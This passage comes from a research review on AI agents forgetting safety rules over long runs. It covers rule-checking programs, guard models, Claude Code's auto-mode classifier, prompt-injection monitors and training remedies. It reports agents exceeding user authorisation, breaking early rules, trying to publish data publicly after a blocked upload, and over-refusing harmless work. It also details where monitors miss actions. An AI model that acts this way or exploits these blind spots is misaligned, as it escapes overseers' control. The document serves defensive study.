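| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Neither change in overall task success was statistically significant, but both gains in violation-free success were. The shop gain almost disappears under a looser reading of the policy, in which one "yes" may cover several announced changes. That reading also lowers the airline's violation rate without the gate from 66.3% to 36.8%. The airline agent made 116 changes with the gate and 353 without it, so part of the improvement comes from doing less. Since more tasks succeeded with the gate, many of the missing changes were probably harmful or unnecessary.

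As with SafeHarness, the researchers did not compare adherence early and late in a run. The gate's rules and its record of facts are outside the context, so they take up no space there and a longer history cannot dilute them. The gate took about 3 microseconds per decision.

### Wrong or outdated boundaries

A program enforces the boundary it has, even if that boundary is wrong. Hu and colleagues had built a different safety program, AEGIS, which adjusts each movement command just before the arm executes it. It encloses the gripper and the obstacle in ellipsoids and limits how fast the gap between them can shrink:

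rate of change of the gap ≥ −10 × gap

When the gripper is 10 cm from the obstacle, the arm can close the gap at no more than 1 meter per second. At 1 cm, the limit is 10 cm per second. The program chooses the permitted command closest to the one the robot-control model proposed. Hu and colleagues proved that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the ellipsoids used to represent them fully enclose both.

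In their tests with full freedom of movement, the robot still collided in 31% of runs. They attribute the failures mainly to perception errors, which the proof doesn't cover. The system sometimes picked the wrong obstacle, put it in the wrong place, or made it too small by discarding too many of the measured points.

A boundary can also become outdated. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a similar safety program the correct obstacle position at the start of each run and never updated it. This lowered the average collision rate from 82% to 21% with stationary obstacles, but only from 76% to 71% with obstacles that moved during the run. Updating the positions at every step lowered the rate with moving obstacles to 27%. SafeHarness faces the same risk in two-goal tasks because it reuses the obstacle box from the first part in the second.

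In software, the equivalent of a wrong boundary is a badly translated rule. When Yu and colleagues turned off the automatic checks on proposed rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. One shop rule blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. People also make mistakes when they write the checks themselves, and one of Reddy and colleagues' four programs, which checked baggage changes, was wrong about 40 of the 42 calls it blocked.

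Replaying old sessions can reveal some of these errors before deployment. In a telecom test, Yu and colleagues' system had reversed the meaning of a sentence about overdue bills, and the resulting rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in replayed sessions that had ended well. Replay doesn't reveal a missing rule as easily. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 concerned two parts of the policy that the system had never turned into rules.

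### Actions that bypass the check

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used the proof language Lean to prove that their program allows a tool call only if the call satisfies the formal policy. Across five Qwen models on τ²-bench, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the program and none with it. The guarantee holds only if every call that matters goes through the program and the program receives correct information about the system.

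A robot arm can still cause a collision if a check covers only some of its parts or movements. AEGIS protects only the gripper, so another section of the arm can hit something. In SafeHarness, the trained robot-control model takes over within 3 cm of the target, and the route check does not examine its movements. A separate grasping check reduces this risk by choosing a safe direction beforehand. The language model also writes its own control programs, so the harness must ensure that none of them can move the arm without a check.

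General-purpose tools create the same problem in software. A check on a delete button does not protect a record that the agent can also delete with a shell command. Sankar and colleagues' program blocks tools whose effects it cannot determine, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped during simulated attacks. *ActPlane* (2026) instead enforces rules in the operating system, because many policies concern the order of events or the flow of data, which a check on a single tool call can miss.

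A check on tool calls also doesn't cover the agent's replies to the user. In Sankar and colleagues' customer service and travel tests, attacks that caused harm through the reply succeeded in 41% of runs without the program and 30% with it.

### Rules that a program cannot decide

A program can check whether a route passes within 12 cm of a box, but not whether a robot is handling something "carefully" unless someone defines the word in measurable terms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of a rule about messages that contain personal information. Deciding whether a message contains such information requires a judge that can make mistakes, such as a language model.

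*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) concluded that fixed programs could enforce 74% of the security and safety requirements in three agent benchmarks, often just by validating a tool's inputs. But someone still has to write those programs. In a medical records test described in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), earlier researchers had hand-written checks for only 23 of 88 rules. An operator who relies on such checks needs another safeguard for the remaining rules.

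Programs can also enforce some rules that the model cannot. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studied cases where the facts that make an action forbidden, such as who is allowed to see a file, never appear in the agent's context. Repeating the rule would not supply those facts, but a program can look them up.

### When the check blocks safe work

Xu and colleagues do not report how often their program rejected a safe route. The higher success rates suggest such rejections were not a major problem in their scenes, but a margin of 12 cm could leave no permitted route on a crowded table. Avoiding an obstacle can also lead to failure later. Hu and colleagues' robot moved around an obstacle into positions that were rare in its training, then behaved erratically and failed the task. AEGIS lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3% on the longest tasks.

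In software, how much rule checks interfere with harmless tasks depends on how well the rules fit the work. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that agents may act only on people, channels and links that the user has named. On workplace messaging tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but success on harmless tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of the harmless tasks required the agent to follow a link or message a channel that it had found while reading, which is also what the attacks made it do. On travel tasks, a similar set of rules reduced success on harmless tasks only from 75% to 70%. Sankar and colleagues saw a loss comparable to the one on messaging tasks when they limited agents to reading data. Attacks hidden in the user's request succeeded in 5.9% of cases instead of 57.9%, but success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

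Designers also have to decide what happens when the check itself fails. If Reddy and colleagues' programs crash, the call goes through, which avoids blocking safe work but removes the protection. Sankar and colleagues' program blocks the call if information is missing.

An agent also has to recover after a block. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues' agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. On τ²-bench, average success was 72.7% without the program, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations. Only the drop with bare refusals was statistically significant. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed 9.1% of the blocked actions when they received explanations, compared with 5.5% when they received bare refusals. The policy would never have allowed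 many of the other blocked actions.

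## Guard models that judge actions from a separate context

A fixed program cannot determine whether "clean up my branches" permits deleting branches that colleagues still use. A guard model, a language model that classifies text or actions as safe or unsafe, can at least make a judgment, and many rules require one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written into instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It estimated that Claude Code's built-in permission rules could express 16.6% of the developers' rules, and human labeling suggested that the true share was lower.

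Whoever sets up a guard model has to choose what it reads. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, gave the guard model Qwen3Guard only the user's request and the proposed command. That input stays short however long the run gets, but it may omit an earlier message in which the user approved the command. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guards on this difficulty by placing the same operation in four authorization contexts. A guard that reads the whole transcript will see the approval, but it will also read all the text that may have weakened the agent's own adherence.

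### Harmful passages in long harmless text

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how text length affects guard models. They took harmful and harmless samples from 17 existing benchmarks and placed each one inside Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. The guard then classified the whole input as safe or unsafe. They had first removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several guards marked as unsafe, so the answer should have depended only on the inserted sample.

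The table shows recall, the share of harmful texts that a guard detected. The average covers all 13 models tested, with the Qwen guards in their strict setting.

| Guard model | 256 words | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 84% | 81% | 79% | 69% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 74% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 88% | 80% | 63% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 16% | 14.5% |
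| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 2% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 13 models | 76% | 45% | 33% | 25% |

The guards accepted harmless texts about as often at the greatest length as at the smallest, with an average change of 1.3 points. Greater length therefore increased missed violations more than false alarms. From 16,384 words on, ShieldGemma classified every text as safe. WildGuard also produced unparseable outputs 40% of the time at the greatest length, and the researchers counted these as wrong answers.

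Material more like an agent's context gave similar results. The average recall of six guards fell from 84% to 49% with source code as filler, and from 69% to 27% with real chat conversations.

Detection also depended on where the harmful passage appeared. In user prompts of 16,384 words, the guards detected passages at the beginning or end 31 points more often than passages in the middle. In model responses, only passages at the beginning had a clear advantage. If the same holds for transcripts, a guard may still overlook the newest action when it is placed at the end.

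### Why the guards miss more

A guard might fail on a long text because of the length itself or because harmless text dilutes the harmful part. To separate the two causes, Chen and colleagues filled some texts with copies of the harmful passage instead of Wikipedia text. Recall then fell 18 points, from 85% to 67.5%, compared with 51 points with the Wikipedia filler. By this comparison, dilution accounts for about two thirds of the 51-point loss. The rest may come from texts that exceed a model's context window or the lengths it can handle well.

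The researchers then changed what six of the guards could attend to in texts of 8,192 words or more. With everything visible, the guards detected 47.8% of harmful texts. When a mask hid the filler and left only the harmful passage, they detected 70.2%, so they could recognize many of the missed passages in isolation. When the mask hid the harmful passage and left an equal amount of filler, the guards still answered "unsafe" in 24.0% of cases. Unless the masking itself disturbed the models, some of the apparent detections in long texts were not responses to the harmful passage, and the real loss is larger than the recall figures indicate.

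A small share of the attention heads accounted for much of the model's ability to find the harmful passage. The researchers picked the 5% of heads that most consistently attended more to that passage than to the filler at every length, and multiplied their attention to it by 2, 4 and 8. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in randomly chosen heads lowered recall slightly. Even the eightfold increase raised recall by less than a third as much as hiding the filler did.

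### Splitting the text or sharpening attention

Neither experiment is a usable remedy, because someone has to locate the harmful passage for the guard. Chen and colleagues propose two training-free methods that don't require this step.

Chunked detection cuts the text into segments of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each one, and marks the whole text as unsafe if the guard flags any of them. A 100-word passage makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word text but 39% of a 256-word segment. The method works with any guard, including one that runs on another company's servers.

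Attention-head sharpening works inside the model, dividing every attention score in selected heads by a number τ below 1 before the scores are converted into weights. With τ = 0.5, a token that had three times the weight of a filler token ends up with nine times the filler token's weight. The attention boosts for agents require someone to mark the text to strengthen, whereas sharpening strengthens the tokens that a head already weights most heavily.

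With either method, the guard first reads the whole text in the normal way. If it answers "unsafe", that verdict stands. Otherwise, the system reruns the guard with the segment length or sharpening strength that worked best in earlier tests on texts of that length and type.

The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really were harmful:

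F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Average F1 across the six guards fell from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768 words. With chunking, it fell only from 85.0 to 79.4. At 32,768 words, chunking therefore recovered 92% of the F1 lost without it, or (79.4 − 40.2) / (82.7 − 40.2). Sharpening helped less, and its best single setting reached 56.2 at that length.

Across five benchmarks, chunking raised the average score of two guards from Nvidia's Nemotron family by 40 points but did not raise PolyGuard's, which was already handling long inputs well. Two of the five benchmarks contain only attacks, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them. With chunking, all six guards scored 100% on one of these two.

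Chunking also caused more false alarms. The share of harmless texts that the guards flagged rose from 16.9% to 29.4% with chunking and to 21.9% with sharpening. Every segment is another opportunity for a mistake. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of harmless segments, and its errors were independent, it would flag this share of harmless texts with 128 segments:

1 − 0.99^128 = 72%

The guards flagged 75% of the longest harmless texts when every segment was 64 words long, and 35% when every segment was 512 words long. These false-positive rates could be higher in real sessions, because the Wikipedia filler had already passed several guards, while an agent's logs and emails have not.

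At the greatest length, the guards processed 2.9 times as much text with chunking as without it, and 1.8 times as much with sharpening.

Chunking suits text that is harmful in itself, such as instructions for building a weapon. But whether an agent may delete a mailbox depends on what the user said, perhaps thousands of words earlier. A guard that sees the deletion in one segment without the user's instruction lacks the information to judge it correctly. Chen and colleagues tested harmful text rather than agents' actions, so their remedy may recover much less when a guard must judge whether an action was authorized.

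### Selecting the text behind an action

Another way to keep the input short is to look for the passages that led to the action. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, built such a monitor to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the user's task, the retrieved text and the proposed action, and measures how much attention the action's tokens give to each earlier token.
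2. A program finds the three stretches of ten tokens that receive the most attention, and keeps 150 tokens before and 50 tokens after each.
3. A monitor model reads these 630 tokens, a one-sentence summary of the task, the action, and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It reasons briefly and answers yes or no.

One rule classifies any instruction to send money to an account as an injection. Another exempts instructions from a source the user named, such as an email the user asked the agent to read.

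Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on six sets of long inputs, including government reports, news articles and program code. The table shows averages over the six sets. Direct attacks insert a plain instruction, and combined attacks use several techniques at once. The task score measures performance on ordinary work when there is no attack.

| Defense | Direct attacks that succeeded | Combined attacks that succeeded | Task score |
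|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 52.2 |
| DataSentinel, an earlier detector | 8% | 2% | 15.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 11% | 0.5% | 52.0 |
| AgentWatcher without selection | 6% | 0.3% | 52.3 |
| AgentWatcher | 3% | 0.3% | 51.8 |

The published results include task scores but no separate false alarm rate. AgentWatcher's task score is within half a point of the undefended model's, which suggests few false alarms on these inputs. DataSentinel also stopped most attacks, but it reduced the score on ordinary tasks by 70%.

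The same monitor did nearly as well when it read the full text, so selection added little, and most of the protection came from the monitor's reasoning and explicit rules. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which also applies rules written by its operator, did well here, and its performance fell the least as inputs grew longer in the LongGuard tests. A capable guard with clear rules may therefore tolerate a long input. But Wang and colleagues report only one average for each set of inputs, so their results do not show at what length such a guard would start to fail.

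Results with tool-using agents were similar. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks with injected instructions, AgentWatcher cut successful attacks from 22% to 1% or less, while task completion fell from 73% to 71%. In another benchmark, the monitor raised a false alarm while the agent was shopping for a pencil set. An email from a woman named Alice asked the agent to buy her a light bulb and gave her account password. The request looks like an injection, but it could also be a real favor between friends. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether Alice is trusted, which the selected text did not show.

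A check took 8.2 seconds on average, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

A monitor that selects whichever text most influenced an action is likely to miss a diluted rule. To catch an agent's own violations, it would need to get the operator's rules from a separate list, as AgentWatcher does with its rules about injections.

### What Claude Code's classifier is shown

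The best-documented guard in wide use belongs to Claude Code. By default, the agent used to ask the user before running commands or changing files, and users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a guard model (which Anthropic calls the classifier) decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the design.

The agent may read files, search text and edit files inside the project without going through the classifier, since version control lets the user review and undo edits. The classifier checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, so it does not check an edit that breaks a user's rule to leave certain project files alone.

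The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's messages, because the agent might argue that an action is safe or that the user has implicitly approved it. It does not receive tool results either, because an attacker's instructions would arrive through them. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds any.

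Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, but the classifier then did worse on a test of overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user authorized while trying to help. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the verdict. When the classifier read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for, so the user's messages are worth including, at least for this task.

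Leaving out tool results makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

Anthropic has since given the classifier some more context, but from sources that the agent and outsiders cannot easily influence. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, the file in which developers write standing instructions for the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness checks the state of the files itself and passes on the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of such additions with the safety organization Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Giving the classifier more verified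 facts from the harness, such as whether a code repository is public, reduced the share of missed attacks from 12% to 7% without exposing it to the rest of the transcript. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

### Missed and wrongly blocked actions

The classifier works in two stages, much like the fast and slow paths of the steering agent for search tasks. A quick filter answers yes or no and blocks when in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons at length before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March:

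| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes almost all false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is the most relevant to agents that forget or stretch their instructions, but it is the least certain. With 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

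In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly inferred from the user's messages that they had consented. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to force an overwrite of the shared code history. Attempts to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

*Ajar* (2026) shows that the user's message strongly affects what auto mode allows. Its researchers put an instruction in the system prompt to make Claude Code propose test actions, and recorded which ones auto mode allowed. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action they presented. This is largely by design, since Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a user who names an exact action overrides most blocking rules, except for a few absolute ones such as the rule against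 sending data to outsiders.

A false alarm rate of 0.4% per action adds up over a long task. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 actions would be 1 − 0.996^200, or 55%. After most of these blocks, the agent only needs to try again.

In one of Anthropic's experiments, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment, and at some point replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 13.6% of cases, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic reports that the classifier's rate did not change with session length.

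That is encouraging, because a guard needs a flat rate to counter decay. It is weaker evidence about subtle violations, since the planted commands were obviously dangerous. Anthropic also does not publish the classifier's rate at each length. The testers knew they were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

Data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

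### When the guard loses the rule too

A guard with its own context can still depend on the agent's history. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push until I review", the classifier treats this as a reason to block pushes until the user lifts the restriction in a later message, even if the agent judges that the condition has been met. The classifier looks for the restriction in the transcript at every check rather than storing it as a rule, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that stated it.

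In that case, the agent and its guard lose the rule at the same time. If the classifier's default rules allow the action, as they do for most pushes to the current project, nothing is left to stop it. Summer Yue's email agent failed this way, and adding a guard that reads the same compacted history does not prevent the failure.

The same documentation describes two safer places for a rule. A rule in CLAUDE.md reaches both the agent and the classifier without depending on the conversation. A deny rule in the settings blocks matching commands before they reach the classifier, and neither the classifier nor the user's messages can override it. But a deny rule has to match a command or tool, so it cannot express a condition such as "until I review".

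### After a block

Blocking a forbidden action prevents harm but does not make the agent follow its rules, because the rule it overlooked is still diluted in its context or missing from it. Suppose an agent attempts a violation in 27 of 100 short runs and 67 of 100 long ones, as in the earlier invented example, and the guard misses 17% of attempts at any length. Violations would then get through in about 5 short runs and 11 long ones. Both figures are much lower than without the guard, but a long run is still about two and a half times as likely to include a violation. To see whether the agent itself has improved, testers have to count attempted violations as well as those that get through.

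When the classifier blocks an action in Claude Code, the agent receives a refusal in place of the tool's result, with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The refusal works somewhat like a reminder, but usually a vague one, because in most sessions it now contains only the name of the matching rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", without a written explanation. Anthropic has not reported whether agents attempt fewer violations after a block.

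Anthropic describes three cases from its own use in which, after a classifier blocked an action, the agent found a safer method or asked the user. In one of them, the agent had failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked that. This case also shows a risk of blocking, since an agent could respond to a block as this one did to the failed upload, by choosing a worse action.

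Repeated attempts give the guard more chances to make a mistake. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed would be 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Auto mode therefore pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, and asks the user to decide.

In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs once they reached the limit, since there was no user to ask. According to the November documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent now keeps working. A few false alarms therefore no longer end an overnight run, but an agent that has lost a rule can also keep attempting actions that the rule forbids.

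## Training models to keep rules over long histories

A rule check or guard model can block a forbidden action without changing the agent that attempted it, whereas training changes the model itself. In principle, a developer could train a model to keep following a rule given early in a long run, without reminders, monitors or attention boosts. There is little direct evidence that this works. The closest experiments trained models on writing style, formatting rules or single exchanges, and none measured adherence to a safety rule at different points in a long agent run.

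### What short examples leave out

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that keep long examples and safety examples separate. The long examples, with inputs of 16,000 to 200,000 tokens, are question answering and reasoning over documents. The safety examples are direct requests, jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its rules) and cases that test for over-refusal. A model trained on such a mixture practices finding facts in long texts and refusing harmful requests, but it may never practice obeying a rule it received 100,000 tokens earlier.

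*DRIFT* (2026) found a comparable gap in reasoning tasks. Models trained on single exchanges improved at math mainly because their first answer was right more often. They gained little on other subjects because they did not learn to respond to feedback that an answer was wrong, as models trained on several turns did. Math is very different from safety, but the result suggests that a skill needed only in later turns may require multi-turn training examples.

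### An early rule, ordinary work, then a forbidden step

A training example against length-dependent decay can follow the test scenarios in *Governance Decay*, with an early rule, a long stretch of ordinary work, and then a request that the agent would normally fulfil by breaking the rule. Training rewards the agent for finishing the task without breaking the rule, or for asking first, and penalizes violations.

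Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, built SCARBench, a test made up of 103 scenarios of this kind. Their main illustration resembles Summer Yue's case, except that after many unrelated exchanges the user tells the agent to resume cleaning up the inbox. A program checks both the tool calls and the final state, so an agent that deletes something without approval and then restores it still fails.

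Each scenario has a short-history version and a long-history version, and the final request in each either restates the rule or leaves it out. The table shows how often agents completed the task but broke the rule, averaged over five runs of every scenario.

| Model | Short, restated | Short, not restated | Long, restated | Long, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
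| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0% | 0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |

GPT-5.5 had trouble only when the history was long and the rule appeared nowhere else. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens over 56 to 160 turns, which is a tiny part of a current context window. Whatever training these models received, they still clearly had trouble keeping rules at a length that agents reach within minutes.

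Developers could use the same four versions as training data. They would also need examples in which the user has withdrawn the rule, and others in which the last request only resembles a forbidden one. Otherwise a model could learn to refuse whenever a history is long. They should also compare the trained model with methods that need no training. For example, when Shen, Zhang and colleagues had a language model store the rule and add it to the resumed request, Qwen3.5-4B's violation rate fell from 31.1% to 4.3%.

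Training is also unlikely to bring the violation rate to exactly zero. The same researchers considered an agent that, if it has behaved safely so far, breaks the rule at the k-th opportunity with a probability of at least ε_k. They showed that if the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … grows without limit, a violation will eventually occur with probability 1, even if the opportunities are not independent. A constant rate of 0.1% satisfies this condition, and so does a rate that falls as 1/(k + 1). If the rate is exactly 1/(k + 1)², the sum stays finite, and half of all agents would never break the rule. To have a chance of never breaking the rule, an agent would therefore need a violation rate that falls quite fast over its history, whereas safety decay makes the rate rise.

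Several groups have published training data that teaches agents to recognize a danger when it appears, which is a different skill from remembering a rule stated much earlier. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes 28,705 agent runs in which a model had inserted risks into tool descriptions, user requests, tool calls or tool results, plus 50,000 harmless runs to keep the trained agent from becoming too cautious. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes 460 runs in which an agent using a computer noticed a risk and still finished its task safely, along with 81 refusals. Its experiments allowed up to 50 steps per run.

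*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward for the whole run that covers safe tool use and well-judged refusals. Such a reward could easily include a penalty for breaking a rule given early in the run.

Safety training can also cause severe over-refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. Both handled every case safely when the text stated the harmful goal directly, but they were less reliable when they had to infer it from fragments. They also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original model.

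### DIAL, with and without earlier turns in training

*DIAL* (October 2026) provides the most direct comparison of short and long training examples. Its method controls how strongly a model follows an instruction, and builds on classifier-free guidance, an alternative to split-softmax. Guidance runs the model twice for every token, so the researchers trained an adapter, a small add-on, to imitate its effect in one run. The model's own weights stay fixed.

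The adapter works at one layer of the model. It receives the instruction through a separate channel, and at every token it computes a direction u and a threshold τ for the model's internal state at that layer:

new state = state + max(0, τ − u · state) × u

If the state already extends far enough in the direction u, the adapter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the adapter moves it just up to the threshold, and a further step adjusts its overall size. A higher adherence setting changes the threshold, so the adapter intervenes more often or more strongly.

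The researchers trained the adapter on single exchanges and tested it in ten-turn conversations with Gemma-2-9B. They instructed the model to express a concept, and two language models rated how well each answer did so from 0 to 2. For comparison, the researchers applied the same training to a LoRA, a small set of trainable changes to the model's weights. This version, DIAL-LoRA, reads the concept from a line at the start of its reply. The first three score columns are for a concept stated only in the first turn.

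| Version | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 10, restated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| DIAL-LoRA | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| DIAL adapter | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 (with prompt) |

By turn 10, the score with the ordinary prompt had fallen from 1.44 to 0.20, close to the score of about 0.16 with no instruction. Restating the prompt in every turn raised the score to 1.27, recovering 86% of the loss without any training. The adapter also weakened, even though it received the concept at every token.

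The researchers then repeated the training with one to four unrelated turns of 200 to 700 tokens before half of the requests. On an overall score that also reflects fluency and relevance, the adapter trained on single exchanges scored 0.75 at turn 10. The adapter trained with earlier turns scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation, about as high as restating the ordinary prompt every turn (1.34 at turn 10). Training with earlier turns took 12 hours of GPU time instead of 4.

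DIAL-LoRA gained nothing from the longer examples, scoring 0.12 at turn 10 compared with 0.16 before. Unlike the adapter, it had to recall the concept from the first turn. The added turns were unrelated to the concept and came before the request, so the training examples probably never included a concept followed by other conversation, which are the first two parts of the example described above. The experiment shows that longer examples can teach a model to apply an instruction it keeps receiving, but it provides no evidence that they teach a model to remember one. To get the adapter's benefit, an operator would need to supply the rules through a separate channel, as CALYREX does with its extra attention layers.

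The test also provides little evidence about whether the training generalizes to conversations longer than the training examples. Ten turns is twice as many as those examples had, but if the replies were limited to 128 tokens, as in the main test of concepts, the whole conversation was probably shorter than the longest examples.

The evidence on DIAL bears only indirectly on safety rules, since expressing a concept is closer to a requirement than to a prohibition. One published example prohibits investment advice, but Gemma declined to give it even without the instruction. The researchers state that DIAL is not a verified safety mechanism, and they found that it can weaken refusals. Phi-4-14B refused to play an evil character when prompted to, scoring 0 out of 100 for the role, but scored 24.4 when the adapter alone supplied the instruction at double strength. Strong steering also reduced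 precision. Gemma put a required word in the right position in 89.5% of cases with an ordinary prompt and in 50% with the strongest steering added.

### Remembering a rule and obeying it

Varshney and Yadav trained Llama 3.1 8B to remember rules from earlier turns. The model had failed to keep an accurate list of formatting rules when only prompted to, so they first trained it to write one, including the withdrawn rules, and to answer in line with it. They then had the model generate new conversations and trained it on its own turns, using only those where the list was exactly right and the answer followed it.

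After this self-training, the lists were correct in 92% of turns with familiar types of rule, but the model followed withdrawn rules almost twice as often as before. The researchers explain that discarding bad examples does not penalize the mistake. They therefore added a third stage with 931 pairs of answers. In most pairs, the worse answer followed a withdrawn rule and the better one did not. The table shows results on 300 conversations, which include some types of rule absent from training. The last column gives the score on IFEval, the general test of formatting instructions.

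| Version | Current rules obeyed | Withdrawn rules followed | Conversations without an error | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% | 72.5% |
| After self-training | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% | 66.7% |
| After the third stage | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% | 66.0% |
| Average of original and final weights | 88.5% | 15.2% | 41.3% | 70.6% |

The third stage barely changed the accuracy of the lists, so before that stage the model could identify the withdrawn rules but followed them anyway. Even ordinary training on single prompts with formatting rules raised compliance with both current rules, to 84.7%, and withdrawn ones, to 16.4%. If the same holds for safety rules, training an agent to keep its prohibitions will also make it refuse actions the user has since allowed, unless the training data include withdrawn rules.

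The final model lost 6.5 points on IFEval. Averaging its weights with the original model's recovered most of that loss and gave the best adherence, but eliminated the benefit for withdrawn rules. Self-training raised adherence at every depth, not specifically in later turns, so none of these versions stops the decay itself. Training and test conversations had only four to eight turns, so the effect at turn 50 is unknown.

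### HIPO

*HIPO*, from March 2026, addresses conflicts between a system prompt and a user. Ordinary preference training combines everything a good answer should do into one score, so a very helpful answer can make up for a broken rule. Chen, Luo and colleagues treat compliance with the system prompt as a condition that the model has to meet before usefulness counts:

maximize: average usefulness − β × distance from the original model

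subject to: average compliance ≥ 0.7

The distance term, weighted by β, keeps the trained model from changing too much. To apply the condition during training, the researchers use a weight λ that adjusts itself:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores each answer twice from 0 to 1. It rates compliance without regard to the user's request, and usefulness without regard to the system prompt.
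3. The training program compares each answer with the group's average on both scores and adds the results, multiplying the one for compliance by λ. Answers with a high total become more likely.
4. If average compliance is below 0.7, λ rises in proportion to the shortfall. If it is above 0.7, λ falls, but never below zero.

The training data were 1,800 pairs of a system prompt and a user request. In half of the pairs, the request conflicts with the system prompt. In one of these, the user asks for a fact, but the system prompt allows the model to respond only with questions. The table shows Llama 3.2 3B's scores on conflicting pairs that the researchers held back for testing.

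| Training | Compliance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Imitating good answers | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| None, with split-softmax | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Rewarding compliance only | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Rewarding usefulness only | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| HIPO | 0.70 | 0.56 |

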